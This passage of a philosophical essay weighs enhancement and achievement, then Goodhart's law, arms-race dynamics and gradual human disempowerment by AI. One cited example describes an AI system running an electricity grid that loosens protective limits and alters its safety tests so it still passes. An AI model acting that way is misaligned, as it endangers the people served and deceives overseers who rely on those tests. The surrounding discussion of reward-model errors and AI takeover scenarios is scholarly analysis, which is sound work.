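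It is hard to see why that should matter so much. Someone can take a memory drug and still be grateful for her mind, much as people with pacemakers are grateful for their hearts. Sandel accepts medicine because it restores normal abilities, but whoever invented the pacemaker surely wanted mastery over the heart. His point about solidarity is stronger, but it concerns enhancement's possible effects on society, and fair taxes and benefits could address it.

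### Games and the value inside an activity

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer who wants the ball in the hole could carry it there, but she accepts rules that forbid this because without them she couldn't play golf. By this definition, anyone who climbs Everest on foot when she could have flown is playing a game. A new power needn't spoil an activity, because people can agree not to use it. But knowing that an easier route is always available may make the activity less fun.

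People can also value an activity for what it produces. A chess player who wins prize money could have got it in other ways, but she can get the pleasure of planning an attack only by playing. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), uses this distinction between external and internal goods to argue for limits on enhancement. He supports improving abilities to levels within or near what people can reach today, but opposes going far beyond them. Radical enhancement might produce more external goods, but he thinks it would sacrifice internal ones.

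The Progress Educational Trust's review of *Truly Human Enhancement* describes his example of a chess player with a chip in her brain. She would lose the experience of developing her skill over the years, and the game would lose its point. The reviewer objects that this assumes both that she would never contribute any ingenuity of her own and that the chip could simulate every possible game. The example doesn't need the second assumption, since chess programs beat world champions without simulating every game. The objection to the first is stronger, but it depends on what the chip does. She would still have to think if it only improved her memory for openings, but if it chose her moves, she would only be watching.

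Agar also argues that people are right to take little interest in what radically enhanced beings do, because they can't accurately imagine doing it themselves. IEET's *Should we bet on radical enhancement?* notes that this argument covers only internal goods. Even for those, being unable to imagine an activity isn't a reason to think it worthless. A child of six can't imagine being absorbed in a novel about a failing marriage, yet adults find such novels worth reading. Radical enhancement may be something people can't evaluate beforehand, like becoming a vampire in Paul's example. Agar does have a good point about external goods that people can get from tools, since someone who only wants to know the best chess move can use a chess program without altering her brain.

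### Nozick's three machines

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined machines that would each supply one thing people seem to want. The experience machine provides any experience, so a man lying in a tank could believe he was writing a great novel. The transformation machine turns people into the sort of person they would like to be. The result machine produces in the world any result they would have produced themselves.

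Nozick thinks people would be reluctant to plug into the experience machine, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. They also wouldn't use the transformation machine to become admirable and then plug in, so they must want more than good experiences and a good character. The result machine is meant to satisfy any wish to make a difference to the world. Nozick is disturbed that the machines live people's lives for them.

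He also considers how often someone uses the transformation machine. After one use, a person would be more capable but would still face obstacles, like someone born with more talent. If she could use it whenever she liked, she could overcome any obstacle by turning into somebody who would find it easy. The reply that stronger people can take on harder tasks therefore works only while those tasks remain difficult for them. In the Everest example, she could choose a harder route and then make that one effortless too.

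Mathematicians recently faced something close to a result machine when the AI company OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts in October 2026. According to Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin said the release had "annihilated" his research field.

Klainerman, a mathematician, answers that mathematics aims at understanding, and that a proof can settle a question without providing much of it. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois later explained why, in terms of the symmetries of the solutions. Mathematicians still use Galois's theory but have largely forgotten Abel's proof. Klainerman's own work on the stability of black holes has produced a proof of well over two thousand pages, and he can think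 of no more important goal than finding a shorter one that reveals the essential ideas.

He expects people to go on inventing the concepts, which is a risky forecast given how fast AI is improving at mathematics. Part of his answer would hold even if he were wrong, because if an AI gave him the short proof, he would still have to understand it for himself. But he couldn't be the first to find it, and for many mathematicians that is a large part of what they have lost.

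### When nobody needs human effort

Yudkowsky follows this kind of progress to an absurd end. Machines do all the work, so people play computer games to avoid boredom. The games take effort too, so people get programs to help with the hard parts, until eventually everyone just stares at a screen showing that they have won.

He wants high challenge instead. He wants technology to remove low-quality work to make room for better work, and he thinks people need goals that are good to pursue, not only good to reach. In a race, he cares that the other runners are real, that he could lose, and that he runs with his own skill and willpower. He makes an exception for goals like curing cancer. If someone had worked on a cure for twenty years and an alien offered one for thirty dollars, he says they should take it, because one patient's suffering outweighs all the fun of solving the problem. Bradford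 also thinks other reasons can outweigh the value of achievement. For example, washing clothes on a washboard would be an achievement, but most people have better uses for the time.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would do in a "post-instrumental" world, where nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. In a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom regards the loss of paid jobs as the shallow version of the problem, which a culture of leisure could solve. In the deep version, even self-improvement is pointless. Tiny robots keep people fit while they sleep, and brain editing teaches them whatever they want to know, so Klainerman wouldn't have to work to understand his proof. In a passage that The Independent quotes, Bostrom suggests that parents might slightly harm their children by looking after them without a machine's help.

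Bostrom is still optimistic. He thinks people could have intense pleasure and a much deeper appreciation of art and science. For those who want something to do, he proposes "artificial purpose", which means adopting a goal, such as climbing Everest, in order to pursue it. Other purposes wouldn't need to be invented, because they depend on who does the task. If a grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, a robot couldn't do it for them. The same is true of some religious rituals and of gifts that people make by hand for friends. In Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom names relationships as one of the likelier sources of purpose. A robot might be a better parent in most respects, but replacing the parent would end a relationship that the child and parent value for its own sake.

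According to one philosophical theory, a meaningful life must produce something of value, and many lives in this world would not. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate what is good. It probably would be for some people. A doctor who found her life's meaning in saving patients might disagree, though even she would presumably prefer that nobody was ill.

Scott Alexander, in *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, doubts that games would survive so easily. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody knows exactly who has talent or which training works best. If a computer could predict exactly how much a lifter would lift from his genes and training, there would be little reason to hold a contest. If everyone had robot bodies, the owner of the best one would win. Alexander is more impressed by Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones without the helpful machines. But a climber who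 fell into a crevasse there might scream that she had changed her mind, so someone would have to decide in advance whether rescuers should listen.

Her case illustrates what a chosen handicap can and can't preserve. If she climbs on foot while a rescue machine hovers behind her, her legs hurt as much as ever, so the effort is real, but she faces no real danger unless she has bound herself as firmly as Ulysses did. She also can't make anyone need her to reach the top. Suits worried about this last loss. At the end of *The Grasshopper*, he imagines people in a perfect world who have been building houses and doing science, then learn that they were only playing games and decide that their lives aren't worth living. His worry seems exaggerated, because people today play games knowing that nobody needs the score, though it is more plausible for someone who has only games.

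### Whether people overrate limits

People may sometimes praise limits because they prefer what they are used to. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check for this in 2006, called the reversal test. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase a human ability and also bad to reduce it, she is claiming that the present level is about the best possible, and she should explain why. If she can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

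They also describe a case in which people would have to act to keep intelligence at its current level. A poison in the water supply is going to make everyone slightly less intelligent, so people take a permanent gene therapy that raises their intelligence by the same amount. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will make everyone more intelligent than people were before the poisoning. Few would want to add more poison to prevent this. Anyone who wouldn't, but who opposes raising intelligence now, has to explain how the two cases differ.

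The same bias may partly explain why people reject the experience machine. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been living in such a machine all along and could now leave. About half said they would stay. If contact with reality mattered as much as Nozick's readers tend to think, more of them should have wanted to leave.

Agar could try to pass the test by arguing that people's values have developed to suit their present abilities, so a large change in either direction would make the two fit less well. Bostrom and Ord accept that this kind of explanation can succeed. But the present fit is unlikely to be perfect, since people with ordinary memories often wish for better ones and hardly ever for worse.

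The woman who refuses the helicopter passes this test easily. She would happily climb a slightly higher or lower mountain, so her objection doesn't depend on Everest being exactly the right height. She objects because in a helicopter she wouldn't be climbing at all.

### Sorting one's aims

Before using a new power, a person can check whether she cares only about the result or also about her own part in achieving it. She can imagine waking up to find that somebody else had already reached her goal, and consider whether she would be just as pleased or would feel robbed.

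| Aim | If it happened overnight without her | What she should hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Her daughter recovers from an illness | Pure relief | Everything that helps |
| Clean clothes | Mild pleasure | Everything |
| Standing on top of Everest | She would have missed the climb | The paperwork, and perhaps the carrying |
| Writing a speech for her sister's wedding | Her sister would be getting a stranger's words | Checking names and dates |
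| Understanding a proof | Only somebody else would understand it | Tedious calculations |

This matters for freedom as well as enjoyment. Brixel (2023), in *Freedom, Desire, and Necessity*, argues that people act autonomously only when they do something for its own sake, not merely as a means. On this view, a washing machine takes over a chore that was never a fully free activity, while a helicopter that replaced the climb would take a free activity away. The condition may be too strict, since a nurse who works mainly for the money can still have chosen her job for good reasons of her own. But it suggests that the first tasks to hand over to technology are those people do only because they have to.

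Her reaction to the imagined morning could mislead her if she only wants the credit. She can check by asking whether she would still want to do the work if nobody ever found out. She can also apply the reversal test. If she thinks she values the difficulty of adding up her household accounts by hand, she can ask whether she would prefer to do it in Roman numerals, which would be harder. If not, she is probably attached to a habit.

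Many aims combine wanting a result with wanting to produce it oneself, and which comes first can depend on how urgently the result is needed. A man knitting a blanket for his newborn granddaughter should buy one if she is cold tonight, and can finish his own in time for her first birthday.

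## When more power brings less: imperfect targets and rivals

Even someone who cares only about results can get less of what she wants by becoming more powerful. Her target may leave out something she values, or her rivals may become more powerful too.

### A target that leaves something out

Suppose a woman has ten free hours a week for running and seeing friends. If she runs for *x* hours and sees friends for *y*, the week is worth √*x* + √*y* to her, so each extra hour of either adds less than the one before. Her watch counts only the hours she runs, and she habitually tries to raise that number. At first she has the stamina for only one hour. Then she finds a drug that lets her run longer, and she keeps increasing the dose.

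| Hours running | Hours with friends | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The extra stamina benefits her up to five hours of running. Her watch shows an improvement every week, but by nine hours she has lost everything she gained. The tenth hour adds 0.16 to the value of her running but takes away her last hour with her friends, which was worth 1.

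Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove general results of this kind. In their model, a person values several things, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and a machine pursues a target that includes only some of them. If the machine settles on a final result, everything the target omits ends up at its minimum, as the woman's friendships do.

Her loss is limited because she can't spend less than zero hours with friends. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns tend to ensure. Second, at least one thing the target omits must be able to get bad enough. If the woman's watch ignored her debts instead of her friends, and she could borrow without limit to pay for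 trainers and races, her loss could also grow without limit.

### A score with errors in it

A target can also include everything that matters but measure it badly. Suppose a website scores flats for rent. Half are good and should score 10, and half are bad and should score 0. But one listing in a hundred has an error that adds a random amount between 100 and 1,000 to its score. The woman always rents the flat with the highest score.

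| Listings she can search | Chance that she gets a good flat |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 95% |
| 100 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

With five listings, she will probably see a good flat and no errors. With a thousand, she will almost certainly see several errors and pick the listing with the largest one. Her search is now 200 times more powerful, but she does little better than if she had taken the first flat she saw.

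This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. The size of the problem depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are fairly common, as they are for wealth, and light-tailed if they are very rare, as they are for height. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a score equal to true value plus an unrelated error. If the error has a much heavier tail than the value, choosing only options with extremely high scores gives, on average, no more true value than choosing at random.

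Even with an accurate measure, a person may do harm by being too selective. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, estimate how selective she can safely be when the measure's errors have thick tails. If the correlation between the measure and the goal is 0.9, she may do harm by narrowing her choice beyond the top 49%. With a correlation of 0.99, she can narrow it to the top 14%. Choosing from the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995, and few measures of a good job or a good partner are close to that accurate.

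### When stronger pursuit stays safe

More power is safe if the target includes everything that matters and measures it correctly. It can also be safe with an imperfect target, provided the errors are small for *every* available option. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains why. If the score is never wrong by more than ε, the option with the highest score can be at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the score can overrate the chosen option by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. It isn't enough for the errors to be small in a few tests, since a powerful search may reach options nobody tested.

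Light-tailed errors are also fairly safe if they are independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that stronger selection then keeps bringing more true value, without limit if that value has no limit. They also tested two models that score the answers of AI systems. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which is encouraging, but Kwa and colleagues think the errors in such models are probably not independent of true value.

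Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. When both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more than the error, the goal still improves as the score rises, even if the two are related. But they also construct a case in which large errors tend to occur where the goal's true value is low, and pursuing the score drives the goal to its minimum. Something similar could happen with job adverts if the worst employers exaggerate most.

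Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, are more pessimistic about very capable agents. They imagine an AI system that runs the software for an electricity grid and aims to reduce outages and pass safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so it loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the tests so it still passes. A clumsy system couldn't have done this. They prove that, under certain conditions, a designer would need to supply an impractical amount of information to make a fixed target safe for a sufficiently capable agent. Their main theorem assumes that the agent can't infer how good one outcome is from how good another is, which is unrealistic, although they extend it to groups of similar outcomes. They also prove that an agent with a suitable target and the right limit on capability can do better than an uninformed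 one, even if it knows very little about what people want (they call this Goldilocks' Law).

The woman with the watch is in a better position than the designer of that system, because she can notice that she misses her friends and change her target. She loses this advantage if the drug also stops her from missing them.

### Rivals who gain the same power

Nadia and Tom are junior lawyers competing for a promotion that is worth 10 to each of them. A pill would let either of them work longer, at a cost of 2 in lost sleep and side effects. If both take it or neither does, each has a 50% chance of promotion. If only one takes it, that person's chance is 90%. The table gives Nadia's expected result first:

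| | Tom doesn't take it | Tom takes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Nadia doesn't take it** | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| **Nadia takes it** | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

Nadia is better off by 2 if she takes the pill, whatever Tom does, and the same is true for him. But if both take it, each gets 3 instead of the 5 they would each get if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Nadia hasn't misjudged her target or reasoned badly, and she would still take the pill if she were cleverer. She could sensibly take it and still wish that nobody had invented it.

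The result depends on what the extra work is for. If the work also earned the firm money, and Nadia and Tom each received 3 more when both took the pill, they would get 6 each and be better off than before. Augmentation is most likely to be self-defeating when people use it to compete for positional goods, whose value depends on how much other people have. A promotion is largely positional. A better memory is positional in a competitive exam, but not when someone uses it to remember her grandmother's stories.

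People seem to care about how they compare with others, though more in some things than in others. In a 1998 survey at Harvard's school of public health, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people to choose between imaginary worlds with the same prices. About half preferred earning $50,000 when others earned $25,000 to earning $100,000 when others earned $200,000. Having longer holidays than other people mattered much less to them. Hypothetical choices are weak evidence of what people would do, but the difference suggests that people would compete less over a drug that made holidays more enjoyable than over one that raised salaries.

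### How an optional power becomes compulsory

An enhancer can become compulsory without anyone ordering people to take it. Suppose ten employees each produce 100 units of work a week, and a pill raises this to 120. Their firm dismisses anyone who produces less than 90% of the team's average. When five people take the pill, the average is 110 and the minimum is 99, so the five who don't take it keep their jobs. When a sixth person takes it, the average rises to 112 and the minimum to 100.8. The remaining four now have to take the pill or lose their jobs, although the firm hasn't changed its rule.

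Parents may face similar pressure. In 2008, 1,400 people from 60 countries answered an online poll by the journal *Nature* about drugs that improve concentration. One in five had taken such drugs for non-medical reasons. Most thought healthy children shouldn't have them, but a third said they would feel pressure to give them to their own children if other children at school were taking them. This suggests that people can feel pushed towards an enhancement they think is wrong. However, readers chose whether to answer and were predicting how they would feel, so the poll doesn't show how many parents would give in.

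On Oshana's account, autonomy requires real power over the direction of one's life, so the last four employees have lost some of it even if the pill improves their thinking. How much they have lost depends on what else they could do. Someone who can easily find another job without the pill is under much less pressure than someone whose whole profession uses it.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that competition could have this effect on humanity as a whole. They aren't describing AI systems that seize power. They think people could lose their influence because companies, governments and individuals keep handing over work and decisions to AI for sensible reasons of their own. The argument has six steps:

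1. Economies, states and cultures broadly serve people at present, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep them on course deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some of these systems already reward things that are bad for people, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively.
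5. A loss of influence in one system leads to losses in the others, as when rich companies lobby governments.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

A firm that insists on human oversight may lose to one that doesn't, much as Nadia loses to Tom if she refuses the pill. Kulveit and colleagues support the second step with the example of states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. The obvious remedy of taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would be risky for the same reason. People would get their income from a state that no longer depended on them.

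The change might begin before AI systems work alone. Sharma and colleagues expect people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. These teams could win because they are faster, even if their work fits human values less well.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, objects that people will still own companies and land when they no longer earn wages, so it expects the income from AI to go to human owners. It adds that if AI systems are truthful and do what people want, they will warn their users about what is happening. Only a few governments and companies would need to agree to stop it, and they would have years in which to notice. The essay concludes that the more serious risks are AI systems with the wrong goals and a small group of people who hold all the power. A reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly asks how shareholders would lose their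 purchasing power, and what would stop politicians from winning elections by opposing the change.

These are good reasons to doubt that *everyone* would lose power. They are less comforting to someone who lives on her wages and owns no shares, as the essay accepts. She might be hardly freer in a world run by a few dozen owners than in one run by nobody.

It is also uncertain whether truthful AI would solve the problem. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors replies that people with perfectly loyal AI representatives might still fail to cooperate. Neighbouring states in an arms race could send brilliant AI diplomats, who might negotiate a settlement or might just find cleverer ways to threaten each other. He thinks the main question is whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together. Nadia and Tom's case suggests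 that intelligence alone won't help, because they both already understand their problem.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out strikes, protest movements and political conflict, although people have often resisted new technologies or changed how others used them. He thinks that fear of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives. This makes a steady loss of human power less likely, but resistance can fail, and it may fail more often once employers and armies no longer need the people who resist.

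### Whether competition can preserve values

In a talk in December 2025, Millidge argued that competition need not destroy what people value. He was responding to a fear, associated with Scott Alexander, that fierce competition between AI systems would eliminate every value except the drive to gain resources. He points out that plankton compete fiercely, yet no single species has taken over the ocean. When one species becomes common, others do well by evolving to exploit or resist it.

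Millidge also thinks that competition produced human kindness. Groups whose members cooperated did better than people who fought alone, so evolution favoured affection and anger at cheats. Societies later turned these feelings into ideals such as justice. He expects AI systems to develop something similar if no system is much stronger than all the others, if they can gain from trade, and if they deal with each other repeatedly and remember who cheated. Their computing power would also have to be limited, so that they follow general rules such as "don't steal" instead of working out each time whether stealing would pay.

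Millidge admits that AI systems may not meet these conditions. Some may become far more powerful than the rest, or merge, or be able to calculate exactly when to betray a partner. One commenter adds that cooperating out of self-interest isn't friendship, since a clever agent will stop as soon as it no longer benefits. Others ask why the cooperation would include humans, given how humans have treated weaker species. That is the most serious difficulty, because Millidge's first condition is roughly equal power. His argument gives some reason to expect AI systems to treat each other well, but much less to expect the same for humans.

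### Warning signs and remedies

A person may be pursuing too narrow a target if her score keeps rising while she enjoys the rest of her life less. She should also be suspicious of a result that looks far better than any before it, since it may be an error. If she would gladly give up her new power as long as her rivals gave up theirs, this suggests she is in a race.

The simplest remedy for a narrow target is to broaden it. If the woman's watch also counted her hours with friends, she could aim for the best total, 4.47. But she may have left out something else, such as sleep. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore consider protecting whatever the target omits. If she reserved four hours a week for her friends, she would run for only six hours even with unlimited stamina, and her week would be worth 4.45. They also suggest regularly updating the target to focus on whatever matters most at the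 time. This works only if the updates are frequent enough to keep up with change, so more powerful tools require more frequent updates.

Limiting the search or the score also helps. Marklund and colleagues mention early stopping, which limits how long a system learns. The woman could likewise choose after looking at five flats. If she wants to use all 1,000 listings, she can treat every score above 10 as a 10 and choose at random among the tens. Her chance of a good flat is then 99%, because errors no longer score higher than good flats.

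Unless Nadia stops wanting the promotion, she can't escape the race by changing her own target, so she needs an agreement with Tom. If they compete for a promotion every year, each could refuse the pill for as long as the other does. With the payoffs in the table, the agreement is worth keeping if there is at least a 50% chance each year that they will compete again, because whoever cheats gains 2 once and then loses 2 in every later round. The agreement also requires that each can tell whether the other has taken the pill.

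With more competitors, a common rule is more practical. Schelling observed in 1973 that ice hockey players might each choose to play without a helmet and still favour a rule that made everyone wear one. A rule against taking a pill would be harder to enforce, because a referee can see whether a player is wearing a helmet but not whether someone has taken a pill. Employers could instead limit working hours, which are easier to check, and the limit would remove much of the reason for taking the pill.

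Kulveit and colleagues propose similar limits for AI, including taxes on AI revenue to support human work and compulsory human oversight of important decisions. They also suggest tracking how much of the economy AI controls, so that people notice early if they are losing influence. They warn that a country that adopted such limits alone could fall behind, and say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. To avoid falling behind, a government could pass its limits now and have them take effect only when its main rivals adopt the same ones.
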